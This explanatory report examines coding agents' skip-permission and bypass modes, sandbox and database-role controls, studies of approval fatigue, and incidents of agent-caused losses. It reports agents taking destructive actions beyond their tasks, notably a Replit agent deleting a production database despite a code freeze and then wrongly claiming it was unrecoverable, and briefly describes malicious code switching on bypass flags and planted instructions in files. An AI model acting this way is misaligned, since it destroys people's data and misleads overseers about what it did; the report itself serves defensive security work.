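The network default is weaker than Codex's. In June, the list of approved addresses was empty by default, and an empty list lets commands contact any address. A team that wants the sandbox to prevent theft has to list the permitted addresses, the forbidden folders, or both.

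As in Claude Code, the agent can ask to run a command outside the sandbox unless `allowUnsandboxedCommands` is set to false. In bypass mode, that request may be approved without anyone seeing it. By default, project settings also override the user's sandbox settings, so a downloaded project could turn off a sandbox the user had enabled. Administrators can prevent this by forcing the sandbox on for the terminal program, but the sandbox is experimental, and the June documentation gives them no reason to rely on it alone.

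Snowflake's *CVE-2026-6442* describes a flaw in versions before 1.0.25 that let commands from untrusted content run outside the sandbox without the user's consent. INCIBE's public record, *CVE-2026-6442* (2026), is dated 16 April.

### A DELETE statement in bypass mode

Suppose an analyst at an online shop asks CoCo to delete old test orders from the sales database. The test orders have no customer number, so the model writes `DELETE FROM sales.orders WHERE customer_id IS NULL`. But real orders placed without an account also have no customer number, so the statement matches 200 test orders and 40,000 real ones.

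In the default mode, CoCo classifies the statement as a write and shows it to the analyst. An analyst who remembers the guest orders will probably refuse it, but one who doesn't may approve it because the condition fits the request.

In bypass mode, CoCo sends the statement to Snowflake immediately, using the analyst's connection and active role. Snowflake checks whether that role may delete rows from the table. The role has that permission because the analyst sometimes corrects orders by hand, so Snowflake deletes all 40,200 rows. The database cannot detect that the analyst wanted to remove only 200.

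Turning on the local sandbox wouldn't change the result, because it restricts shell commands and CoCo sends this statement through its SQL tool. If the agent used a shell program to send the `DELETE` instead, the sandbox's file limits wouldn't help, because the orders are on Snowflake's servers, not on the laptop. Blocking the program's network access could stop that, but the SQL tool would still work.

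Snowflake also offers a cloud sandbox, which runs the agent's commands in a container that Snowflake manages. This keeps the agent away from files on the analyst's laptop, but the order table isn't stored there. Snowflake's *CoCo CLI cloud sandbox* directs users to local mode if they need read-only SQL or a restricted session scope, which limits the agent's database privileges. Those two controls are more useful for this task than the container.

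Read-only SQL would have stopped the deletion. In this mode, Snowflake rejects everything except `SELECT`, `EXPLAIN`, `SHOW` and `DESCRIBE`, and nobody can turn the restriction off within the same database session. Administrators can make the mode the default and lock it. It suits an agent that only answers questions about data, but the analyst in this example needed to delete something.

### Limiting what the agent's role can do

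Snowflake recommends a read-only role for production and a broader one for development. If the analyst's only role couldn't delete orders, the statement would fail in any mode.

However, many users hold several roles. CoCo's default mode prompts before the agent switches between them, but bypass mode lets it switch without asking, so starting with a read-only role gives little protection if the user also holds one that can write. The variable that restores prompts for SQL writes would still trigger a prompt for the `DELETE`, even though Snowflake puts role changes in a different category. It is safer to give the agent an access token tied to one limited role.

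A restricted session scope addresses the same problem without changing the user's roles. The agent can do something only if both the user's role and the scope allow it. Snowflake made the administrator's version generally available on 3 September (*Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)*, 2026), and the version that users apply to their own chats followed on 14 September.

In one example from Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents*, an administrator lets agents read data across the account but write only to a shared test database and each user's personal database. Under this scope, the agent's `DELETE` on `sales.orders` would fail. The analyst could still run the same statement by hand, because the scope applies only while an agent is active. Snowflake's servers, not the program on the laptop, enforce the limit, so it still applies in bypass mode.

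Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, tested this separation with one user and one role. Snowflake rejected writes to production tables, changes to table structure and role switches in CoCo's session, but allowed them in the user's ordinary SQL worksheet. This is only one test, but it supports Snowflake's account of the separation.

A scope can still leave gaps if it lets the agent run stored procedures, which are programs saved in a database. Some of these run with their owner's privileges instead of the caller's, so they can change tables that the agent can't change directly. Snowflake's example for production allows stored procedures across the whole account, so a team that copies it should first check what those procedures do. Snowflake's ready-made scope `SNOWFLAKE$DATA_READ` excludes stored procedures.

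Blocking a powerful role may also leave the agent with that role's privileges, because roles can inherit privileges from other roles. If the analyst's main role inherits from the blocked one, the agent keeps those privileges unless the administrator also blocks the main role or lists only the roles the agent may use. A policy attached to an individual user replaces the account-wide policy, so a looser policy for one engineer can cancel a strict company-wide limit for that person.

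If none of these limits was in place, the shop has to recover the orders from a backup or an earlier version of the table. Snowflake's query history can help the analyst find the statement and when it ran. Users can see their own history immediately, but the account-wide view that administrators use can lag by up to 45 minutes.

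## Why do vendors offer these flags, and how many developers use them?

Vendors offer skip-permission flags because many users want to leave an agent working on its own, and permission prompts require someone to stay at the keyboard. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions in June 2026 started in bypass mode.

The reasons below come from both vendors and developers. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. They recruited people through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, so people with strong views on permissions may be overrepresented. More than half of the survey respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil, and everyone described their own behaviour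 from memory. The study is therefore a better guide to people's reasons than to how common those reasons are.

### Long tasks and repeated prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) acknowledges that frequent prompts kept users from starting a large task and walking away. If a prompt appears two minutes after a developer leaves for an hour-long meeting, the agent does nothing for the other 58 minutes.

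In the talk *Living dangerously with Claude*, Willison (2025), a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", says that Claude Code feels like a completely different product when the flag removes the permission prompts. In one project, he started a fresh Docker container and told the agent to get a text-recognition model running on unfamiliar hardware. It took 40 minutes and three more messages from him, and he had breakfast in the meantime. He also warned against using the flag outside a sandbox.

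People who stay at their desks also complain about the prompts. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that approving actions defeats the point of a faster tool when "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and sometimes goes straight to bypassing permissions. Another said there were too many requests to go through. In the survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time. This is approval fatigue, the habit of approving prompts without reading them after seeing many. People who no longer read the prompts save time by skipping them and may not feel they lose anything.

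Deadlines have a similar effect. An interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work said he would read nothing, test the result and ship it. Anthropic says fatigue was pushing engineers at Gusto, a payroll software company, towards bypassing permission checks altogether before it adopted auto mode.

A sandbox would also spare these users many prompts, but it takes more work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users have to configure a sandbox for each new capability, and that tasks that need the network or the host machine break the isolation. The flag needs no upkeep. If a build fails inside the sandbox, a developer can spend an hour finding out which folder or address the sandbox blocked, or restart the agent with one extra option.

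Vendors also gain from longer uninterrupted runs. Anthropic says auto mode makes its models for long-running work more practical to use, and that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted it ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). That figure is for auto mode, not skip-permission flags, and those customers may already have been more productive.

### Unattended builds and parallel agents

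Developers also use the flag for unattended runs. Skeptiklog (2026), an anonymous blog, recommends combining the flag with Claude Code's non-interactive mode for shell scripts and automated builds.

Builds don't always need the flag. For a build with a fixed set of commands, Anthropic recommended `dontAsk` mode in September 2026, with a list of the commands the agent may run. That suits a job that only runs the test suite. It is less useful for finding out why last night's build failed, because the agent may need to read a log, install a missing package or try another compiler version, depending on what it finds. For work that has to run fully unattended, Anthropic suggested the flag, provided the agent runs in a container, a virtual machine or a similar isolated environment.

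Running several agents at once produces more permission prompts. A developer with four sessions open has to switch to whichever one has stopped, work out what it was doing, and judge whether the command makes sense. Without prompts, Willison finished three side projects in 48 hours while he did other work. None was a priority, and he might not have started them if each had needed his attention every few minutes.

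Anthropic's engineers also described using several agents in parallel, in February 2026, to build a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions a computer can run. According to the blog post *Claude Code dangerously-skip-permissions*, their script repeatedly started Claude Code with the flag on, with a note to run it in a container. With prompts on, each agent would have stopped at the first command that needed approval.

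### Machines that are already isolated

Permission prompts add little protection in a disposable container that holds no credentials, because a developer can discard the container if the agent damages it. Anthropic originally presented the flag for use in such containers. In July 2025, its list of command-line options included the flag with the note "only in Docker containers without internet". Anthropic still gave much the same warning in September 2026, and OpenAI sets a similar condition for Codex's `--yolo`.

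In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of developers said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Three interviewees said they paid less attention to prompts there because they relied on the sandbox.

But users have to meet this condition themselves. Claude Code's check for the root account doesn't stop someone from using the flag under an ordinary account on a laptop full of cloud credentials. Someone who learned about the flag from a container tutorial can run the same command on a work machine.

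### A warning in the name

Other developers put warnings in names before coding agents existed. React, a widely used library for building web pages, has a property called `dangerouslySetInnerHTML` that inserts raw HTML, the code that defines a page's content, without React's usual protection. If an attacker supplied that HTML, it could run the attacker's code in visitors' browsers. React's *Dangerously Set innerHTML* explains that the library's developers chose a frightening name because they wanted safe operations to be easy and unsafe ones to require an explicit statement of intent.

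They also made accidental use harder. The property accepts only a specially structured value, so a developer who passes it ordinary text gets nothing on the page.

A distinctive name also helps code reviewers. React's *Design Principles* gives ease of searching a large codebase as a reason for long names, and mentions that the `dangerouslySetInnerHTML` property is hard to miss in a code review. Biome, a tool that checks code for problems, also has a rule that reports the property as an error by default, according to its page *noDangerouslySetInnerHtml (JavaScript)*.

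Claude Code's flag gets less of this benefit because developers usually type it on their own laptops, where nobody else sees it. React's property sits in source code, which colleagues often review before release. If the flag ends up in a shared script, a reviewer can notice the word "dangerously". Not every equivalent option contains that word, so a security team searching its scripts needs a list of all the names.

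Still, a named flag is easier to find than the alternatives. If vendors removed it, some developers would probably write rules that approve every command, and those rules would be scattered through settings files without a name that warns of the risk.

### Does the warning deter people?

People find ways around long names. For React, a package called *dangerous-components* offers the same function under a shorter name, and its documentation lists easier typing as the first reason to use it. Some Claude Code users have set up an alias, a short command that stands for a longer one. Skeptiklog describes one called `clauded`, which starts Claude Code with the flag on, so a developer who uses it every day never has to type or read the word "dangerously". Composio's *Claude Code’s --dangerously-skip-permissions*, a first-person account, blames the convenience of such an alias for making the writer's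 own disaster easy.

Willison's audience of Claude Code enthusiasts cheered at the slide where he told people always to use the flag, but not at the next one, where he told them never to use it.

These are anecdotes about people who like the flag. Its name may have put off many cautious users, who have little reason to write about an option they rejected. The name also gives newcomers who copy the command from a web page at least one warning.

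In Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people use its agents, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The share was over 40% among users with 750 sessions, according to the software company Cosmic. So any deterrent effect seems to weaken with experience. But part of the rise may be due to people who distrust the agent giving up long before their 750th session.

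The one-time acceptance dialog, in which users take responsibility for what happens, is even less likely to deter regular users. In June 2026, Anthropic's security documentation also stated that users were responsible for reviewing commands before approving them. In bypass mode, most commands run without an approval prompt, so users take responsibility for actions they won't see beforehand.

In a company, the person who accepts may also lack the authority to take that risk. The analyst in the earlier example could click through such a dialog, but the 40,000 customer orders belong to the shop. The dialog informs a first-time user, but after that it mainly moves responsibility from the vendor to the user, so a security team shouldn't count it as a safeguard.

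### What Anthropic's usage figures count

Anthropic published its June figures in the August post that announced auto mode as the default for several plans. The figures support that decision, so the company had a reason to publish them. They are still the most direct evidence available for Claude Code, because outsiders don't have Anthropic's usage records. They don't cover other vendors' products.

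The 25% is a share of interactive sessions, so a small group of heavy users could account for much of it. It excludes unattended runs, where the flag is probably more common. Anthropic also doesn't separate sessions in containers from those on ordinary laptops, so the figure doesn't show how many sessions put anything valuable at risk.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That group includes both developers who clicked "don't ask again" once for `npm test` and those who skip prompts all day, so the share who had ever used bypass mode is at most 62% and may be much lower.

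By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic says 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node.js. An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so a rule that approves every `python` command lets the agent do almost anything in Python without asking for permission.

Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. The share of active users with a rule this broad was nearly half in the first case and about 24% in the second. Either way, many people in Manual mode had given up most of the protection that prompts offer for shell commands, and a security team that looked only for bypass mode would miss them.

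The company's engineers say many users set up such rules for convenience. They consider the rules a serious gap, and Claude Code ignores the broadest ones in auto mode so that its automatic reviewer can still check those commands.

These figures all predate 14 August, when auto mode started to become the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Some people who used bypass mode to avoid prompts may have switched to auto mode since then. Those who had already set bypass mode as their default kept it, although Claude Code could offer them the switch once.

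### UpGuard's count of public settings files

In January 2026, the cybersecurity company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub projects and counted how often each permission appeared. Each file held the permissions for one project. The table shows some of the commands that the files allowed with any arguments.

| Command allowed without a prompt | Share of files | What it lets the agent do |
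|---|---|---|
| `find` | 29.0% | Search for files, and also run other commands on them |
| `rm` | 22.2% | Delete files and folders |
| `curl` | 21.3% | Download from or send data to any address |
| `git push` | 19.7% | Publish code to a shared project |
| `python` or `python3` | 14.5% | Run any Python code |
| `node` | 14.4% | Run any JavaScript code |
| `bash` | 2.6% | Run any shell command |

UpGuard (2026) presented these results as "YOLO Mode" risks in a press release on 4 February and said that one in five developers had given agents unrestricted access for high-risk actions. The data don't quite support either description. The files contain allow rules, which apply in Manual mode, and they don't show who used bypass mode. The percentages are shares of files, and a developer with several public projects could be counted several times. The release also promotes an UpGuard product that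 detects broad permissions, so the company benefits if readers find the results alarming.

The files may not represent developers in general. Claude Code users normally keep this kind of settings file out of shared projects, so the sample contains only people who published theirs. They may be less careful than average, or they may have seen no harm in publishing a file without passwords. The sample also leaves out companies that keep their code private, although a corporate security team has to worry about developers at those companies. It could also understate the problem, because a developer who always uses the flag doesn't need to write allow rules.

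Users may also save a broad rule without intending to. When a user keeps approving similar commands, Claude Code offers to save a rule. UpGuard says the suggested rule can cover a command with any arguments, so a user who meant to allow one download may have allowed all downloads made with that command.

UpGuard's 14.5% for Python and Anthropic's 43% for interpreter rules can both be right. UpGuard counted rules in individual projects, whereas Anthropic counted people, who may have such a rule in only one of their projects. Anthropic's data are also five months newer, and the company says the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

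Only 1.1% of UpGuard's files contained any deny rule. Developers can also write deny rules in other settings files, so the share who use them is probably higher. Even so, 1.1% is low compared with the share of practitioners who say they set limits on agents. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never let one run commands as root. Without a deny rule or a sandbox, those limits depend on developers noticing a dangerous request when a prompt appears, and bypass mode removes most prompts.

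## How well do people catch dangerous commands at the prompt?

People miss most dangerous commands at the permission prompt, according to a study Anthropic published on 7 August 2026. Each of its 1,053 testers saw one dangerous command among ordinary prompts, and 143 (13.6%) refused it. Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). On these figures, a developer who skips the prompts gives up a check that stops about one dangerous command in seven. The share could be higher or lower for developers in their daily work, because the testers weren't working on their own code. In another experiment, which described each action in plain language, people refused far more of the actions they hadn't asked for.

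### One swapped prompt

Anthropic hired the testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

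Testers refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A developer in Manual mode could easily see 50 prompts in a morning. The automatic reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat.

Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start, which would explain part of the fall from 17% to 5%.

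### Warnings on phones and in browsers

Researchers saw people ignore security prompts long before coding agents existed. Salerno and colleagues cite studies of Android phones, in which users paid limited attention to permission requests and often didn't understand them. In web browsers, people's responses depended on how a warning looked, and their attention fell as they saw the same warning again, which psychologists call habituation. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research which found that people also watch automated systems less closely when they are busy with something else. Developers often use coding agents so that they can do other things.

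An agent's permission prompts are also harder to judge than a phone's. A phone prompt covers a fixed resource, such as the camera or the contact list, while a coding agent's prompt covers a command the agent has just written, so the developer has to work out what the command will do and whether the task needs it.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 agent products used approval prompts in April 2026. It compares the resulting fatigue to that caused by browser warnings, and says that a single request to reorganise a login module can trigger dozens of prompts. It still rates approval prompts as a strong safeguard, because every sensitive action needs a person's consent. Anthropic's testers approved 910 of 1,053 dangerous commands, so that rating is hard to defend for long sessions.

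### What people caught that the reviewer missed

Anthropic published four counts: the two totals, the 800 commands that only the reviewer blocked, and the 6 that only the tester refused. The other figures in this table come from subtracting those counts.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

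If every command had needed approval from both the reviewer and the tester, they would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the reviewer alone. That would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%, but every tester would have had to keep answering every prompt.

Testers refused six of the 116 commands that got past the reviewer, but their overall refusal rate of 13.6% would predict about 16. The commands the reviewer missed were probably harder for people to recognise too. A security team that multiplies the two miss rates is therefore likely to underestimate how many commands get through both checks. Here, that calculation gives 9.5%, but 10.4% got through.

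The combined figure also depends on people behaving the same way with a reviewer in place. They might read more carefully if only a few doubtful commands reached them, or less carefully if they trusted the reviewer to catch everything. Anthropic's experiment didn't test either possibility.

### Reasons to doubt the 13.6%

Like the usage figures in the same article, the study supported Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default. Willison accepted the main point, writing that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely, but he noted that the automatic reviewer would still have let 11% of the commands through.

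The testers may not have been typical developers. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its article but "paid developers" in a chart caption. Professional testers may not read shell commands fluently, so the study may underestimate what experienced developers catch. The testers also had nothing to lose if a command destroyed a practice project. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, so detection in everyday work could be even lower.

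Some people may also be more careful than the average suggests. In its spring description of auto mode, Anthropic wrote that the change was "arguably a regression" for people who manually approve every action with care. The August study tested each person only once, so it can't show whether some people would catch dangerous commands consistently.

The test used only clearly dangerous commands. In real work, a command is often dangerous only in context, and both people and the reviewer would probably miss more of those. But people sometimes have information that the reviewer can't get. The analyst in the earlier example might have remembered the guest orders, which appeared in neither the `DELETE` statement nor the request. Wang and colleagues argue for keeping people involved because much of what a user intends never appears in the prompt they type. Because the dangers in the test were obvious,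 people had little chance to show this advantage.

Anthropic also didn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so nobody can tell how many of the 143 refusals came from recognising the danger. Someone who refused one prompt in ten at random would also have caught about 10% of the dangerous ones. In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The testers' 5% after 50 prompts is close to that, which suggests that by then many were hardly distinguishing between safe and dangerous commands.

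### Better results with plain language

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a much higher detection rate under different conditions. People who don't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions that the day's tasks required.

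Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain words, including the amount, the recipient or the data involved. Overreach made up more than a third of the actions, so participants had reason to stay alert, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session. Yan's participants had also just answered questions about which kinds of action they would allow, and the study took only about 11 minutes. It shows how well people can judge clear prompts at the start of a session, but it didn't test them after an afternoon of shell commands.

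People also judged some kinds of overreach harmless. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. A low refusal rate can therefore mean that people read the prompt and didn't mind the action.

Participants spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. At that pace, a developer who received 200 prompts in a day would spend more than 26 minutes answering them.

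People who saw fewer prompts weren't more careful in Yan's experiment. Another 35 participants first chose a rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then received about 11 prompts instead of 18. Yet they approved 66.8% of the overreach they were shown, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every action. The experiment doesn't show why, and some of these participants joined after random assignment ended. Still, a team that adds a few ask rules to bypass mode shouldn't assume its developers will study the remaining prompts more closely.

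### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It started with sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model then graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. It found that 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained an action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as harmful as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

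These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on which sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and 63 in each caused serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, including those 63, the share would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, including the 63 harmful ones, perhaps because a blocked command also triggers a review, the share would be 2.4%, even though both modes had the same number of harmful sessions. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions of each kind it flagged, or what triggered the flags.

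The two groups of users probably did different work as well. Auto mode was optional at the time, and Anthropic advised people to review high-stakes changes to infrastructure themselves. Anyone who followed that advice did their riskiest work in Manual mode, so mistakes there were more likely to reach a production database. The broad allow rules that many people use in Manual mode may also have let some of the harmful commands run without a prompt.

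Other differences could make auto mode look worse than it is. For example, its sessions tend to run longer without interruption, which leaves more time for something to go wrong in each one. The real gap could therefore be larger or smaller than the published one. The comparison deserves less weight than the experiment, in which testers and reviewer judged the same commands. The comparison also leaves out bypass mode, so it doesn't show how much harm prompts prevent compared with having none.

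### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's August article, and 93% according to its spring article. Most commands that an agent proposes are routine, and if 97% of them were safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%, so neither figure proves that people have stopped reading the prompts.

Anthropic contrasts this with the agent's plans, 39% of which users reject. So users don't approve everything Claude Code shows them, but they seldom reject a plan because they spotted a danger. A developer may prefer another design, or may have left something out of the original request. Plans are also easier to judge than commands, because they are written in ordinary language and cover the whole task.

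Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers in August and September 2026 supports this reading. When asked why they step in while an agent is working, 65% said that it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% that it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Developers seem to watch mainly for whether the agent is doing the right job, which is much easier to see in a plan than in a series of shell commands.

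Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they also supervise agents by setting limits in advance, planning with them and checking results. A developer who skips prompts can still do all of this. But checking results comes too late to save a deleted database, and an approved plan doesn't cover a command the agent adds later because of an instruction planted in a file.

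### Careful developers approve without looking too

Wu and colleagues also asked how often developers approve seven types of action without close review, such as running destructive commands or using the internet. Sixty-four percent said they often did so for at least one type. The share was 61% among developers who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. A company therefore can't assume that developers who review code carefully also check actions carefully before approving them.

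Developers who knew about the risks weren't more cautious either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and see more prompts. The survey doesn't represent developers in general and can't show causation, but it gives security teams little reason to expect that warning people about incidents will change how they answer prompts.

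People may also overrate their own care. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, which allowed more than one answer, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that 36 people supervising an agent on programming tasks were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible error. They were reviewing finished work rather than permission prompts, but the result is a reason to treat the 47.7% as an upper estimate of how many people read requests carefully.

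In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at an agent's requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. One interviewee recalled a request to delete the whole C drive, and described questioning such requests before deciding. People can catch a mistake like this at the prompt because the command shows what will be deleted.

### Commands that don't show their effect

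Many commands don't show what they will change. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, attribute 31 of 290 public reports of agents mishandling files partly to prompts that showed a command but not its effect. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. The prompt showed a chain of shell commands that checked for the file, edited it and searched it afterwards. The user had to decode the chain to find out that it changed only that word. Codex also offered to stop asking about that editing command in future.

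A short command such as `npm test` can hide more than a long one. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, which compiles a Rust program. If the project contains a malicious library, the command can read the developer's private login key and change the terminal's start-up files. The prompt would look the same as usual, so a developer could read every character and still approve the command. Anthropic's testers had an easier task because the danger was visible in the text of their commands, but most of them still clicked "approve".

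Prompts would be more useful if they described the command's effects, such as which files will change, how many rows will be deleted or where data will go. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs, which show line by line what changed in a file, are less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review. One respondent wanted the agent to explain what it had changed before asking for approval. But a planted instruction could distort that explanation too, so it is safer for the program to measure the effects itself, for example by running the command on a copy of the files.

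Automatic reviewers have the same difficulty when they see only a command's text. In tests described in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), five such systems let harm occur in 14.8% to 18.8% of tasks, compared with 19.7% without any approval. A system that also received a report of each command's observed effects let harm occur in 6.7%.

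## What damage has been done when agents acted without approval?

Coding agents have deleted production databases and, according to one user, a whole home directory. In August 2025, malicious code turned on agents' skip-permission flags and used the agents to search developers' machines for credentials. The flags' role in accidental losses is less clear. No public account shows that a flag was on in any of five well-known accidents between July 2025 and April 2026. In most of them, the agent had access that its task didn't need.

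A skip-permission flag causes a loss only if, without it, a prompt would have appeared and somebody would have refused it. Excessive access causes a loss if the action would have failed with credentials limited to the task. The same loss can have both causes. A company that bans the flag but leaves a powerful token on a laptop still depends on a developer to refuse a harmful action when prompted.

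### What 290 public reports contain

The most systematic evidence comes from Zhong and colleagues, who collected 290 public reports of agents mishandling files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues and the rest from social media (31), product forums (25), blogs (18) and the National Vulnerability Database (11). The reports cover 13 products, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). They excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action.

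Of these reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a weakness without showing any harm from it.

The researchers read 100 reports by hand and defined a set of labels for the causes. An agent then labelled all 290 reports, and the researchers compared its labels with their own for the first 100. They refined the definitions as they reviewed the agent's output. A report could have several causes. The model was a contributing cause in 168 reports, the program around it in 218, and the user's review of the agent's actions in 105.

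Automatic approval, such as YOLO mode, accounts for 80 of those 105 reports, or 28% of the whole collection. Some of the 80 may describe weaknesses rather than losses. The label also doesn't show that an approval prompt would have helped. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so some of these users would probably have approved theirs too.

In one report, a user turned off Cursor's delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

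### Why the reports can't give a rate

The 80 reports alone are not enough to calculate how often agents cause harm, because people don't file bug reports about sessions that end without any. The reports are consistent with one loss in every thousand sessions run without permission prompts, or one in ten million.

The 28% is close to Anthropic's figure of 25% for interactive Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode, but that doesn't show that the flag adds hardly any risk, because the two figures measure different things. The 28% describes reports about 13 products over two years, including weaknesses that hurt nobody, while the 25% describes one product's sessions in a single month.

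Reporting habits also distort the collection. Products whose users report bugs on GitHub are easier to study than those whose users phone a support desk. Some people may not mention that they had turned the prompts off, in which case the figure of 80 is too low.

The researchers attribute 130 reports to a wrong action by the model and only 21 to prompt injection. Attacks are probably underrepresented, because a user who doesn't notice that their keys were stolen can't report the theft. In 8% of the cases where the researchers could tell, the affected user never noticed the problem and security researchers reported it instead.

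The collection is more useful for describing the harm. Among the 207 reports of confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 44% involved overwritten or corrupted files, 39% deletion and 17% leaked secrets. In 42%, the harm reached outside the project folder. Among cases where the researchers could judge recovery, 23% ended in total loss, 17% ended in partial loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to undo.

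In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. This matters most in unattended runs because nobody is there to notice the problem.

### A database deleted during a code freeze

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, an online coding platform, deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing the agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change production systems, and had told the agent not to go ahead without human approval.

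The published accounts mention no skip-permission flag, but the result was much the same as in bypass mode because the agent could send commands to the production database without a person confirming them. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction to the model, and apparently nothing in the program enforced it.

Much of the coverage repeated the agent's own explanation that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards, when the user asks for one. This agent was also wrong when it told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, he wrote that the rollback had worked, and Replit later confirmed that a backup had restored the data, according to SFist (2025).

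Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent. Had the databases been separate, an agent working in development could not have reached the live data to delete it, whatever the model did.

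### A home directory on a Mac

The evidence is weaker for a deletion that a Reddit user reported in December 2025. According to a copy of the post on Campfyre, *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, the user had asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old project. The agent ran a deletion command that listed three project folders and then the user's entire home directory. Docker, which sells a sandbox for coding agents, dates the post to 8 December and says it passed 1,500 upvotes within hours.

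The story's popularity doesn't confirm it. The description of the command comes from Claude, which the user asked to examine a log after the event. Willison quoted the same passage when he noted the case the next day. In tamnd's *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, some commenters doubted that the event had happened. One of them complained that the poster had replied to others without addressing the skip-permission flag.

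So outsiders don't know whether the flag was on. If prompts were on, the user may have approved the command without reading all of it, or an earlier allow rule may have covered it. In any of these cases, a sandbox that limits writes to the project folder would have blocked all deletions outside that folder. As of autumn 2026, Claude Code's check on critical paths also covers such a deletion.

It is also uncertain whether the deletion could be reversed. The user was still trying to find out when they wrote the post. @IT's *「本番データベースが消えた」だけじゃない、AIコーディングエージェントがやらかした暴走“6選* (2026), a Japanese summary of Docker's incident list, calls recovery impossible, but the original post doesn't say that.

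### The Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had an interruption in Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend. It affected one region in mainland China and reportedly lasted about 13 hours, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* summarises a Financial Times report in which people familiar with the event said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that it had decided to delete and re-create the environment.

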